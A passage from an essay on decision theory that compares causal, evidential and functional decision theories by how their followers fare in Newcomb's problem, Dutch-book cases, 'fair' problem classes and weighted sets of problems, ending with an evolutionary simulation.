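EDT and CDT agents can agree about how much a typical two-boxer gets. A CDT agent who knows that she will take both boxes gives p a value of about 0.01, so she expects $11,000, and an EDT agent would calculate the same figure. They disagree about what she would have got by taking one box. The CDT agent says $10,000, because box B would probably still have been empty, while the EDT agent says $990,000. Comparing actual payoffs can't settle this, since each agent receives only the payoff of the act she performed.

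People sometimes switch between measures of winning without noticing. *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* calculates the CDT agent's expected payoff for each act, using an arbitrary probability p that the million is in the box. It then calls two-boxing "of course, the wrong answer", because the predictor gives the million only to people who take one box. The expected payoffs measure what each act would cause, but the verdict relies on what one-boxers and two-boxers receive.

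The policy measure depends on when the agent chooses her policy. If she chose before the predictor examined her, her choice would affect the prediction, and even a CDT agent would prefer one-boxing. Once the predictor has made its prediction, a CDT agent evaluates policies as she evaluates acts, and finds two-boxing $1,000 better.

The average payoff of followers matches EDT's own measure in Newcomb's problem, but not in every problem. With transparent boxes, EDT agents average only $11,000, although each one sees what is in box B and then chooses the act with the highest expected payoff given that act.

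### "Why ain'cha rich?"

David Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers had taken to taunting two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells reconstructs the argument behind the taunt in two ways. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the first version runs:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the highest expected return ($900,000, against $101,000 for two-boxing).
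2. A choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return.
3. Therefore, one-boxing is the only rational choice.

"Expected return" here means the expected payoff given the act, so the second premise is just a statement of EDT, and a defender of CDT has no reason to grant it.

The better version treats rationality as an explanation of wealth:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT are richer on average than agents who follow CDT.
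2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. Therefore, EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT does not.

Both sides accept the first premise, which follows from the description of the problem. The satirical dialogue *Newcomb University* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed as saying that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us.

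Defenders of CDT reject the second premise. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that the predictor rewards irrationality, and Lewis agreed. By the time the agents choose, only the one-boxer has a million dollars waiting for her. She ends up richer because she had a better opportunity, and she would have gotten another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

Wells supports this reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if and only if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, one-boxers will be much richer, but nobody would conclude that one-boxing is rational, since each of them gave up $1,000. According to Wells, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and fills the opaque box for agents with a certain neural property,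 then that property explains the one-boxers' wealth, just as blue eyes do in Bluecomb.

A one-boxer can answer that eye colour has nothing to do with how people decide. A green-eyed agent in Bluecomb would not get the million by reasoning differently, whereas an agent in Newcomb's problem would get it if she reasoned differently before the scan. EDT agents also take both boxes in Bluecomb, because they already know their eye colour and their choice gives them no more evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem the agent hasn't seen her scan, so her choice is her best evidence of what it showed.

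The demand for equal opportunities also has a problem. Wells says that agents have equal opportunities only if they choose in the same circumstances, and he follows Lewis in defining circumstances by what does and doesn't depend causally on the agent's present act. The test therefore holds the contents of box B fixed, as a CDT agent would. An EDT defender can complain that this begs the question against her, just as the premise about expected return begged it against CDT. So Gibbard and Harper's reply gives CDT agents a consistent explanation of why they are poor, but it gives one-boxers no independent reason to accept that explanation.

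### A fair game that EDT agents lose

Payoffs can reveal irrationality when every agent has the same chances. In Wells's Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. An agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Agents who pay lose $2,000 a round on average, while those who take it for free gain $1,000, and the difference is due entirely to their choices.

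CDT and EDT agents would both take this box for free. Wells then adds a predictor, who forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box and switches on a light according to this rule:

| Contents of the box | Forecast | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | Take it for free | On |
| Cheque | Buy it | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Invoice | Take it for free | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Invoice | Buy it | Off |

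The agent may look at the light before she chooses, at no cost. Or she can pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose an EDT agent looks, and the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and she buys, the predictor forecast that she would buy, and the only possible outcome in the table is a cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is two in three, and she expects to gain $2,667. If the light is off, she expects to lose $3,667 by buying and $4,000 by taking the box for free. She therefore buys whether the light is on or off.

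Before she looks, however, she knows that paying for the box would waste $3,000, because the coin toss has already determined what is inside. She also knows that she would buy if she saw the light, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 a round on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000. Neither agent's choices change if the predictor is right 99% of the time. Here the CDT agent can ask why the EDT agent isn't rich, and Wells concludes that we should give up EDT.

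One objection is that the EDT agent loses money only because she can't bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why the EDT agent does worse.

Ahmed and Huw Price had a better answer to an earlier case of this kind, by Frank Arntzenius. The agent must bet on either the Yankees or the Red Sox in each of a long series of baseball games, of which the Yankees win 90%. A bet on the Yankees risks $2 to win $1, and a bet on the Red Sox risks $1 to win $2. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. An EDT agent then always backs the Red Sox, because a winner would rather gain $2 than $1 and a loser would rather lose $1 than $2. She loses 70 cents a game on average, while anyone who always backs the Yankees gains 70 cents. Ahmed and Price pointed out that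 this comparison mixes the standpoints before and after the prediction. Among agents who have heard that they will win, those who back the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among those who have heard that they will lose. Before hearing anything, EDT agents prefer the Yankees.

That answer is weaker against Wells's case. Among agents who have seen the same light, those who buy the box do better on average, but the EDT agent pays the $2,000 before she sees the light, when she expects a CDT agent to finish $2,000 ahead of her. The case shows that EDT agents can foreseeably end up poorer, but it doesn't count against every theory whose followers one-box. Buying always costs $3,000, and the coin alone determines the contents, so the best policy from the prior is to look and take the box for free. A UEDT agent follows this policy and earns as much as the CDT agent.

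### Greene's success-first theory

Preston Greene has given the fullest defence of ranking theories by payoff. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) says that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the perspective they have when they decide. In his later work on "success-first" decision theory, he looks for theories whose followers do well, instead of starting with an account of expected utility and accepting whatever payoffs it brings.

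This approach doesn't vindicate EDT, because EDT agents do well in Newcomb's problem but not in the transparent version. With a 99% accurate predictor, CDT agents average a total of $22,000 over one round of each, EDT agents average $1,001,000, and agents who choose the policy that is best according to their prior average $1,980,010.

Greene also proposes using experiments, rather than systems of axioms, to study what a way of deciding causes. Random assignment would address the complaint about unequal opportunities. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigned agents to take one box or both in Bluecomb. Blue eyes would be equally common in the two groups, and the two-boxers would earn $1,000 more on average. If she randomly gave agents the disposition to one-box or to two-box before the brain scan in Newcomb's problem, the one-boxers would end up far richer. The groups would not differ systematically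 in any other way, so the disposition itself would have made the one-boxers rich.

But she could also wait until after the scan and randomly make agents take one box or both. Full boxes would be equally common in the two groups, so the two-boxers would earn $1,000 more, as in Bluecomb.

Both experiments measure causal effects, so a defender of CDT can accept both results, but will say that only the experiment after the scan tests the agent's choice. Greene gives weight to the earlier experiment because he doesn't think the time of decision deserves special authority. His approach answers the charge that one-boxers were merely lucky in their opportunities. It still needs the premise that success over the whole process is what makes a choice rational, and many defenders of CDT reject that premise.

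### Each theory wins by its own measure

Caspar Oesterheld argues in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that there is no agreed way to tell which of two theories does better, even in a single problem. No agent scores higher than an EDT agent on the expected payoff given the act, or higher than a CDT agent on the expected payoff caused by the act. Oesterheld suspects that finding a neutral measure would be as hard as finding the correct decision theory, since knowing which expectation to score agents by would mean knowing which one they should maximise.

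Even a simple record of past payoffs can favour one decision theory over another. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld 2018) shows that an agent who learns to choose whatever has worked best so far ends up following EDT. In repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing would have the better record. A person who judges acts by such records is using EDT's measure, even if she doesn't intend to.

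This is a strong argument against the claim that one-boxing "just wins", but it is about expectations. If a theory's followers hand over money they could have kept, and are worse off however things turn out, they lose on any interpretation of "expected". Both sides might have to accept a measure that counted only such losses.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) try to find a loss of this kind. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller forecast what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her forecast is 75% likely to be right.

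Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be his probability that she expected him to buy nothing. The three add up to 1. Each box contains money unless she expected him to buy it, so the chance of money is p₀ + p₂ for box 1 and p₀ + p₁ for box 2. These chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. A CDT buyer can't affect yesterday's forecast, so he expects at least one of the boxes to contain ½ × $3 = $1.50 or more on average. He buys that box for an expected profit of at least 50 cents.

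But whichever box he buys, the seller is 75% likely to have expected this and left it empty. On average it contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so he loses 25 cents. Once he has paid, he agrees with this figure because he knows which box he took. EDT agents don't buy, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think FDT agents don't either.

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent could say that she never had a chance to win the million. This buyer has no such excuse, since he could have declined the offer and lost nothing. The seller also has an incentive to find him and make the offer, whereas nobody profits by setting up Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't require a good theory to earn the most in every problem, since they accept that someone could always reward agents simply for following a rival theory.

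The seller needs very little skill to profit, though a defender of CDT might object that she could never forecast the buyer's choice well enough. If she were right only 60% of the time and put $2.25 in a box she expected the buyer to leave, he would expect at least $1.125 from one of the boxes but lose 10 cents on average. People are often predictable even when it costs them money. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online and had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost by October 2020.

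The buyer could protect himself by choosing between the boxes with a coin toss that the seller can't predict, which would gain him 50 cents on average. But CDT gives him no positive reason to toss the coin, and the seller could respond by emptying both boxes whenever she sees him toss it. Oesterheld and Conitzer think a more promising repair is to let the buyer have several probability distributions and judge each option by the one under which it does worst. He would then decline the offer and could still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he would no longer be following CDT in its usual form.

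The 25-cent loss is only an average, and a CDT agent can dispute which average matters. He could add that an EDT agent who declines passes up a good bargain. The seller probably expected her to decline, in which case each box contains $3 and she could have bought either for $1.

### Losses that are certain

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice. On Monday, after making her forecast, the seller offers not to sell the boxes on Tuesday if the buyer pays her 20 cents. A CDT buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, so he treats his Tuesday purchase like any other event he can foresee, and he expects it to cost him 25 cents. So he pays the 20 cents. He is then certain to be 20 cents poorer than if he had declined both offers. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

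In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz notes that Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute this behaviour to "orthodox CDT". The purchase on Tuesday causes the trouble, since an EDT agent would also pay on Monday if she knew she would follow CDT by Tuesday. A modified CDT agent who chose a whole policy on Monday would refuse to pay the 20 cents. But the forecast was already in place by Monday, so he would still lose money on average if he were offered only the boxes.

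The EDT agent in Wells's game also suffers a sure loss. She pays $2,000 and takes the box for free. If she had looked at the light and taken the box for free, she would have been exactly $2,000 richer, however the coin landed. Both agents can make the same excuse, since the CDT agent can't rely on himself to decline the boxes on Tuesday and the EDT agent can't rely on herself to take the box for free after seeing the light.

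Wells accepts such an excuse only if every theory has the same trouble when its followers can't bind themselves. By that rule, the $2,000 loss counts against EDT, because CDT agents avoid it, and the 20-cent loss counts against CDT, because EDT agents avoid it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think CDT's inconsistency is worse than other familiar ones. A CDT agent who would commit to one-boxing before the brain scan but two-boxes afterwards can say that she lost control of the forecast in between. An EDT agent who would commit to leaving the $1,000 before she sees two transparent boxes, but takes both afterwards, can say that she has new evidence. In their example, nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. EDT also does better by this test in Wells's game, because the light is new evidence. But it is hard to see why a rational agent should pay $2,000 to avoid free information. The statistician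 I. J. Good proved a theorem that gathering evidence before a decision is always rational if it costs almost nothing, and EDT agents violate it.

Avoiding guaranteed losses is the best candidate for a measure that both sides must accept, since everyone prefers more money to less in every possible case. Orthodox CDT and EDT agents each fail it in one of these games. UEDT agents pass in both games because they compare whole policies using their prior. UCDT agents also pass in both if the seller models their algorithm closely enough for her forecast to depend on its output.

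### How much winning leaves open

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) doubt that measures of this kind can do much to rank theories. They are responding to people who say we can settle the choice between CDT, EDT and their rivals by seeing which gets the most utility. They argue that every precise meaning of "winning" either lets a very wide range of beliefs and decisions count as rational or replaces our real goals with some other objective.

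Avoiding certain losses is too weak a criterion for winning. An agent can meet it by acting as if she had some prior and some utility function, but it doesn't specify which ones. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent whose prior gives heads a probability of 1 in 2 pays the $100, while one whose prior gives heads a probability of 1 in 200 refuses. Neither policy guarantees a loss, so we need some other principle to say that the second agent's prior is unreasonable.

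Winning could also mean approaching the best possible payoff over many trials, but people often can't try again after a serious mistake. Or it could mean having worked in the past, but past success is a reason to favour a method only if we believe that whatever made it work will continue, and past success can't by itself justify that belief. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses.

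Their argument applies to anyone who infers "this theory is correct" from "these agents get more money" without saying which measure they used and why it is the right one. This holds even if nobody thinks avoiding certain losses settles everything.

Anti-realists about decision theory claim that no fact makes one theory correct. In their view, asking for the correct decision theory is like asking for the correct programming language. They start from the question of whether an agent would do better by one-boxing or two-boxing, which can mean several things. If we mean "what would happen if a miracle changed her act after the forecast?", two-boxing is better by $1,000. If we mean "how much do people who make each choice receive?" or "what would happen if an engineer had built her differently from the start?", one-boxing is better. Once we say which question we mean, the answer follows from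 the description of the problem, and anti-realists think there is nothing further to discover.

Some critics reply that people before modern chemistry also had several useful ways to classify materials, and that chemists then found one far better than the rest. Decision theorists may yet do the same. Finding such a theory would give us a good reason to use it, but anti-realists can accept that some theories are more useful than others for a given purpose and still deny that there is a further fact about which choice is rational.

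The ambiguity doesn't prove them right, because even if "better" may have several meanings, one of them may still be the one that matters for rationality. Comparing payoffs can't settle which one it is, because both sides already agree about the amounts, as came up in the 2019 exchange. Someone who compares theories by payoff can leave this dispute open if she says what she wants a theory for, whose payoffs she counts, and over which problems she adds them up.

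## Which problems belong in the comparison

Two people who score decision theories the same way can still rank them differently if they use different problems. For example, CDT agents earn more than EDT agents in Wells's game with the light, but less in Newcomb's problem. The choice of problems is open to argument because no theory's followers can earn the most in all of them, as a short proof shows.

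### Why no theory is best in every problem

Take any two theories, A and B, whose followers would act differently in some situation. Call this situation the test, and suppose that A's followers would press a red button there and B's followers would press a green one. Now put the agents in a second situation:

1. A predictor simulates the agent in the test.
2. If the simulated agent presses green, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in a white envelope. Otherwise she leaves the white envelope empty.
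3. She puts $1,000 in a brown envelope in either case.
4. She tells the agent all this and lets her take one envelope.

B's followers take the white envelope and get $1,000,000, while A's followers can get at most $1,000. If the predictor paid for pressing red instead, A's followers would get the million. The same construction works for any two theories that ever lead to different acts, so every theory has a rival that beats it in some problem.

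The predictor only has to know what an agent would do in the test, not which theory she follows. Similarly, no strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas does best against every opponent. A strategy that ever cooperates earns less than it could have against an opponent who always defects, and a strategy that opens with defection earns less than it could have against an opponent who never forgives a defection.

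Even absurd decision rules do well in some problems. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. They do badly in almost every problem, but would do very well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* concedes that always jumping off the nearest cliff would also win in a few narrow circumstances, though not on average.

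Careful defenders of a theory therefore claim that it does best in some restricted class of problems. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) claimed that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate followers of that theory, a predecessor of FDT, "on a large class of problems" if they had the option. The strongest claim of this kind is problem class dominance, which means that one theory's followers do at least as well as another's in every problem in the class and better in at least one. Dominance is only impressive if we have a reason for choosing the class other than that the favoured theory wins there.

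### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory dominates on the class of all problems. They restrict their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. This excludes cases such as the following:

- Someone misinforms the agent about what her options will pay.
- A mind reader gives $1,000,000 to agents who she predicts follow EDT.
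- A mind reader gives $1,000,000 to agents who she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In the last case the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in all fair problems, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They admit that nobody has yet defined fairness precisely.

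"Behaviour" has to include what an agent would do in circumstances that may never arise. In the mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer has a program that would publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once she runs it, the agent can stop it only by sending her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving her letter. CDT and EDT agents would pay, so they get letters. FDT agents would refuse, so a perfect predictor leaves them alone. An FDT agent's gain therefore depends on how she would respond to a letter she never receives. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* quotes a draft he refereed, which explicitly refers to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior".

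In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harder case, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. FDT agents always lose, while CDT and EDT agents may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair, and suggest comparing the FDT agents' results with those of CDT agents who have to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent. They don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem.

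This is a serious gap. The punishment in the footnote depends only on what the agent does, so on a literal reading the problem is fair and FDT does not dominate CDT on fair problems. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, CDT agents play against copies of CDT agents and FDT agents play against copies of FDT agents, so the comparison already relies on the kind of translation that Yudkowsky and Soares can't yet define. A precise definition would have to specify when two such games count as the same problem.

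Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, instead asks whether a problem's conditions for reward and punishment essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. He calls the problem theory-intensional if they do and theory-extensional if they don't. He also requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate, since we wouldn't expect a flu treatment to cure people who only think they have the flu. Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional because a reliable predictor is one who is likely to have predicted whichever choice the agent makes. But Greene's criterion alone does not exclude the mind reader who pays agents for how they would act in another problem, since her conditions for payment don't refer to their theory either.

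### Whether Newcomb's problem is fair to CDT agents

If Gibbard and Harper are right that the predictor rewards irrationality, Newcomb's problem would belong in the same category as the alphabet case. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a LessWrong essay, describes their view as the dominant one in decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever theory she uses to decide. They accept that it would be unfair to punish agents for their decision procedures, but think it is fair to reward or punish them for predicted acts. They also say that "the problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation only when we already know from other cases that a theory is bad, as we do with the alphabetical theory. Using it as an independent argument against one-boxing assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

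Adam Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* makes the complaint that such problems are unfair to causal decision theory (CDT) look weaker. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, works in a building where each electrical outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches. If the outlet predicts a touch, it shocks the person either way, slightly worse if they don't touch it. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shock and plays a pleasant melody if they do touch it. Touching is therefore better whatever the outlet has predicted, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock each time, while freshmen walk by unharmed. A defender of CDT can say that people like Causey typically get a shock whatever they do, and that he sensibly chooses the milder one. But it is hard to say that the outlets discriminate against his theory, since they also shock the building's cats when the cats touch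 them.

Schwarz thinks the word "depends" in the definition of fairness hides the disagreement. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that if "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents. CDT's defenders will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. In his view, FDT comes out ahead only on a peculiar reading of "depends" tailored to it. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* compares Newcomb's problem to a case in which a predictor pays people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and argues that both unfairly tie money to the agent's judgments about a decision problem. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 post that defends FDT, argues that the predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful option,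 since usefulness is a causal notion.

A substitution test avoids the word "depends". We replace the agent with one who follows a different theory but would behave exactly the same way in the problem. The problem is fair if the chances of each payoff stay the same under every such replacement. Newcomb's problem passes if the predictor forecasts behaviour, because a CDT agent who had bound herself to take one box would probably find the million. It fails if the predictor looks only at something else, such as whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed, because two agents who act alike could then have different chances of finding the million.

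This test doesn't use any theory's formula for expected utility, so a defender of CDT can agree that Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense. The test answers the complaint that the predictor singles out CDT agents, but it doesn't resolve the earlier disagreement about performance measures.

### Newcomb's Revenge and its mirror image

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and the agent's options are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has tried to detect what she would do in the original problem. He put a million in the opaque box if he concluded that she would take both boxes there, and left it empty if he concluded that she would take only one.

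Everyone should take both boxes in Revenge, and followers of all the theories do. If the demon makes no mistakes, agents who would two-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,001,000, while those who would one-box, including FDT, EDT and UCDT agents, get $1,000. Schwarz uses this case against the argument that becoming a one-boxer would pay. He thinks Revenge is no more far-fetched than Newcomb's problem and no less fair, because in each case someone gives a million dollars to agents with a particular disposition.

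Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness excludes Revenge only because it requires the payoff to depend on behaviour in the problem at hand. Without a reason for this requirement, Schwarz could fairly say that they added it to protect FDT. The substitution test supplies a reason. Agents who all take both boxes in Revenge still receive different amounts, so we can't use the results to judge whether anyone handled Revenge well. They show only the value, in a world with such demons, of being a person who would one-box in some other problem. Someone comparing choices within a problem therefore has a reason to leave Revenge out. An engineer deciding what sort of agent to build has no such reason, because she should care about the value of that disposition.

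Suppose we reverse the rule in Newcomb's problem itself, so that the predictor fills the opaque box only if she expects the agent to take both boxes in this very problem. FDT agents then take both boxes, as CDT agents do, and each gets $1,001,000. So FDT agents don't always take one box, and they do as well as CDT agents when the predictor rewards taking both. They do worse in Revenge because the demon acts on what they would choose in a problem they aren't currently facing.

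*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* pairs Revenge with a mirror image called Newcomb's Apology, in which the opaque box holds a million if the agent would take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Everyone again takes both boxes, but now agents who would one-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,001,000 and those who would two-box get $1,000. If an example like Revenge is enough to discredit FDT, Apology should discredit CDT too.

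### Agents who don't know which problem they face

The post's further reason for excluding Revenge is that the problem requires deception. Under the post's rules for fair problems, predictors may simulate agents perfectly but may not use information about an agent's decision theory. The agent must also know everything about the situation in advance, including what kinds of simulation she might be in.

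Suppose an FDT agent knows that the demon will offer a simulated version of her Newcomb's problem and then use the result to fill the boxes in Revenge. The simulated agent and the real agent hear different offers, so the agent's function can return a different answer to each. The real agent's payoffs are:

| Simulated agent, offered Newcomb's problem | Real agent, offered Revenge | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
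| One box | One box | $0 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

She does best by taking both boxes each time, including when the demon offers her Newcomb's problem, and she gets as much as a CDT agent. To make her lose, the demon has to convince the simulated agent that she faces an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

If predictors may deceive agents in this way, any theory can win. In the discussion below the post, its defender imagines telling agents that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT agents all choose A and get nothing. Agents who follow "Bad Decision Theory", which is to do the opposite of what CDT recommends, choose B and get $10.

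A commenter objects that if the demon tells the simulated agent that she is a simulation, her answer no longer shows what she would do in a real Newcomb's problem. The defender replies that she only has to know that she might be a simulation, and how likely each kind of simulation is. His example pairs a Mini Newcomb, with stakes of $1 and $1,000, with a Bloody Revenge, with stakes of $1 million and $1 billion, in which the payoff depends on the agent's answer in Mini Newcomb. If both games are in play and the agent cares equally about them, she will two-box in Mini Newcomb. One-boxing would gain her $999 in Mini Newcomb but cost her $1 billion in Bloody Revenge, so two-boxing would be better even if Mini Newcomb were a million times as common. FDT therefore gives no fixed answer to Mini Newcomb until we specify which other problems might depend on that answer.

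These rules may protect FDT but also remove its best-known advantage over CDT. Another commenter points out that a CDT agent who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, since a simulated choice affects what the predictor puts in the real box. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or real, and cares about the real agent's money. One-boxing then has an expected benefit of ½ × $1,000,000, compared with ½ × $1,000 for taking the extra box, so she one-boxes, as FDT recommends. Newcomb's problem separates the two theories only if she is confident that she is real, or if the predictor can forecast her choice without a simulation that she could mistake for her own situation.

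But Schwarz's demon doesn't need a simulation either. He could study a scan of the agent's brain, as many versions of Newcomb's predictor do, without telling anyone anything false. The agent in front of the boxes then knows which problem she faces, and an FDT agent who would one-box in Newcomb's problem still gets only $1,000. The charge of deception doesn't apply to this version of Revenge, so a defender of FDT has to exclude it on the ground that the payoff depends on behaviour in another problem.

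### Adding up the problems with weights

Instead of deciding which problems to exclude, we could include them all and count some more than others. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes giving each problem a weight, multiplying each theory's payoff in the problem by that weight, and adding up the results. The weights add up to 1. With predictors who never err, the scores are:

| Problem | Weight | FDT agent | CDT agent |
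|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | w | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Revenge | r | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Apology | a | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor pays agents who follow CDT | c | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor pays agents who follow FDT | f | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Leave out the last two rows for now. The FDT agent's lead over the CDT agent, in dollars, is:

999,000w − 1,000,000r + 1,000,000a = 999,000w + 1,000,000(a − r)

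If Revenge and Apology have equal weight, they cancel and the FDT agent leads by 999,000w, which is positive if Newcomb's problem has any weight. The last two rows add 1,000,000(f − c), which is also zero if f equals c. The post concludes that by symmetry only the fair problems affect the ranking.

The result depends heavily on that symmetry. With weights of 0.4 on Newcomb's problem, 0.5 on Revenge and 0.1 on Apology, the CDT agent leads by $400. The post defends equal weights by analogy with no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method beats all others when every possible problem counts equally. It suggests that anyone who runs into such a theorem needs a prior, a view about which problems are more likely.

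Setting r equal to a is a choice of prior, and a reasonable one for someone who knows only that the two demons use opposite rules. But Schwarz says that, without more information about the world, we can't tell whether an agent is more likely to face Revenge or Newcomb's problem. If someone responded by giving those two problems a weight of ½ each and Apology none, the CDT agent would lead by $500, because the FDT agent's $999,000 advantage in Newcomb's problem is slightly smaller than her $1,000,000 disadvantage in Revenge. If all three problems have equal weight, the FDT agent leads by $333,000. Not knowing whether Revenge or Newcomb's problem is more likely doesn't justify leaving out Apology, which is as easy to imagine as Revenge. However, the mirrored descriptions of Revenge and Apology are no evidence that the two situations are equally common.

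An agent who knows the weights can also use the formula to decide what to do. If she chooses her response to Newcomb's problem as part of a policy, and knows that the demons in Revenge and Apology act on this response, she should one-box when the sum is positive and two-box when it is negative. In these three problems she will never do worse overall than a CDT agent who always takes both boxes. This is consistent with the proof that no theory is best in every problem, because she can still lose in a particular problem, and she can lose overall if she has the wrong weights.

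### Whether real life can supply the weights

Perhaps we could base the weights on the problems that agents actually meet. Greene suggests something similar for agents with limited time and thinking power, which is to stipulate a set of problems, an ability level and a time limit, and then rank theories by their weighted average success.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that problems like Newcomb's come up all the time because people constantly decide how far to trust one another based on character. Demons who punish people for being trustworthy are rare. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives the example of an employer who will hire someone only if she thinks he won't slack off. People also reveal much about the rules they follow, sometimes in blog posts.

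This seems a better argument for FDT than symmetry is. An employer who hires people because they were honest in some other job resembles the demon in Apology. Some employers resemble the demon in Revenge, such as a firm that wants negotiators who would break a promise when it suited them, but they are probably less common. If so, a is greater than r, and the FDT agent's lead grows.

It is less clear how much this favours FDT. Schwarz replies to the commenter that Newcomb-like problems may be common only if people care about nothing except money, pleasure or years in prison. A CDT agent who also cares about integrity may keep her word, just as Schwarz's proud CDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer. Many everyday cases would then have some weight in the comparison, but the theories would not differ in them. Anyone estimating the weights from ordinary life would also have to decide how often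 people can predict one another well enough for an FDT agent to treat their predictions as depending on her decision function.

Frequencies are also hard to use because an agent's theory affects which problems she meets. In the mechanical blackmail, suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Of 10,000 agents disposed to pay, all get a letter, and together they lose $10 million. Of 10,000 disposed to refuse, nine get a letter, and together they lose $9 million. The refusers do better on average, losing $900 each instead of $1,000. But among agents who get a letter, refusers lose $1,000,000 each and payers lose $1,000.

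In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he would test theories across a wide range of problems "no matter how these problems came about". He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, although he admits he can't prove it is the right test. A defender of FDT would count all 20,000 agents, including the 9,991 refusers who never heard from the blackmailer.

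## A simulated population of competing decision theories

Topper's preprint *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, posted in May 2020 and revised in April 2021, simulates an evolving population in which FDT and CDT agents compete. It reports that FDT does well in both classical games and Newcomb's problem. Any such simulation requires choosing which games the agents play and whose payoffs count.

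### How the population evolves

Each agent is a small program that follows one fixed rule. In the prisoner's dilemma there are FDT agents, CDT agents and "cooperators", who cooperate with everyone, and each type starts with a third of the population. In every generation, the simulation pairs agents at random and each pair plays the game. New agents equal to 1% of the population are then born, and types that earned more on average get more of the births. Another 1% die, and 0.1% of agents mutate, each taking a type drawn at random from all the types, including its current one. Agents don't learn, so a theory spreads only if its followers leave more copies.

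Before choosing, each agent receives a signal about the other's type. At an accuracy of 0.9, the signal is correct 90% of the time and indicates each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. The signal is essential to FDT's success because an FDT agent aims to cooperate with other FDT agents and defect against everyone else.

Topper discusses EDT but ran no EDT agents, so the simulations compare FDT only with CDT and with simple fixed rules.

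### The prisoner's dilemma with good signals

The payoffs are 10 for defecting alone, 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone. Equivalently, each player starts with 4, loses 3 if she cooperates, and gains 6 if the other player cooperates. Two cooperators therefore get 4 − 3 + 6 = 7 each.

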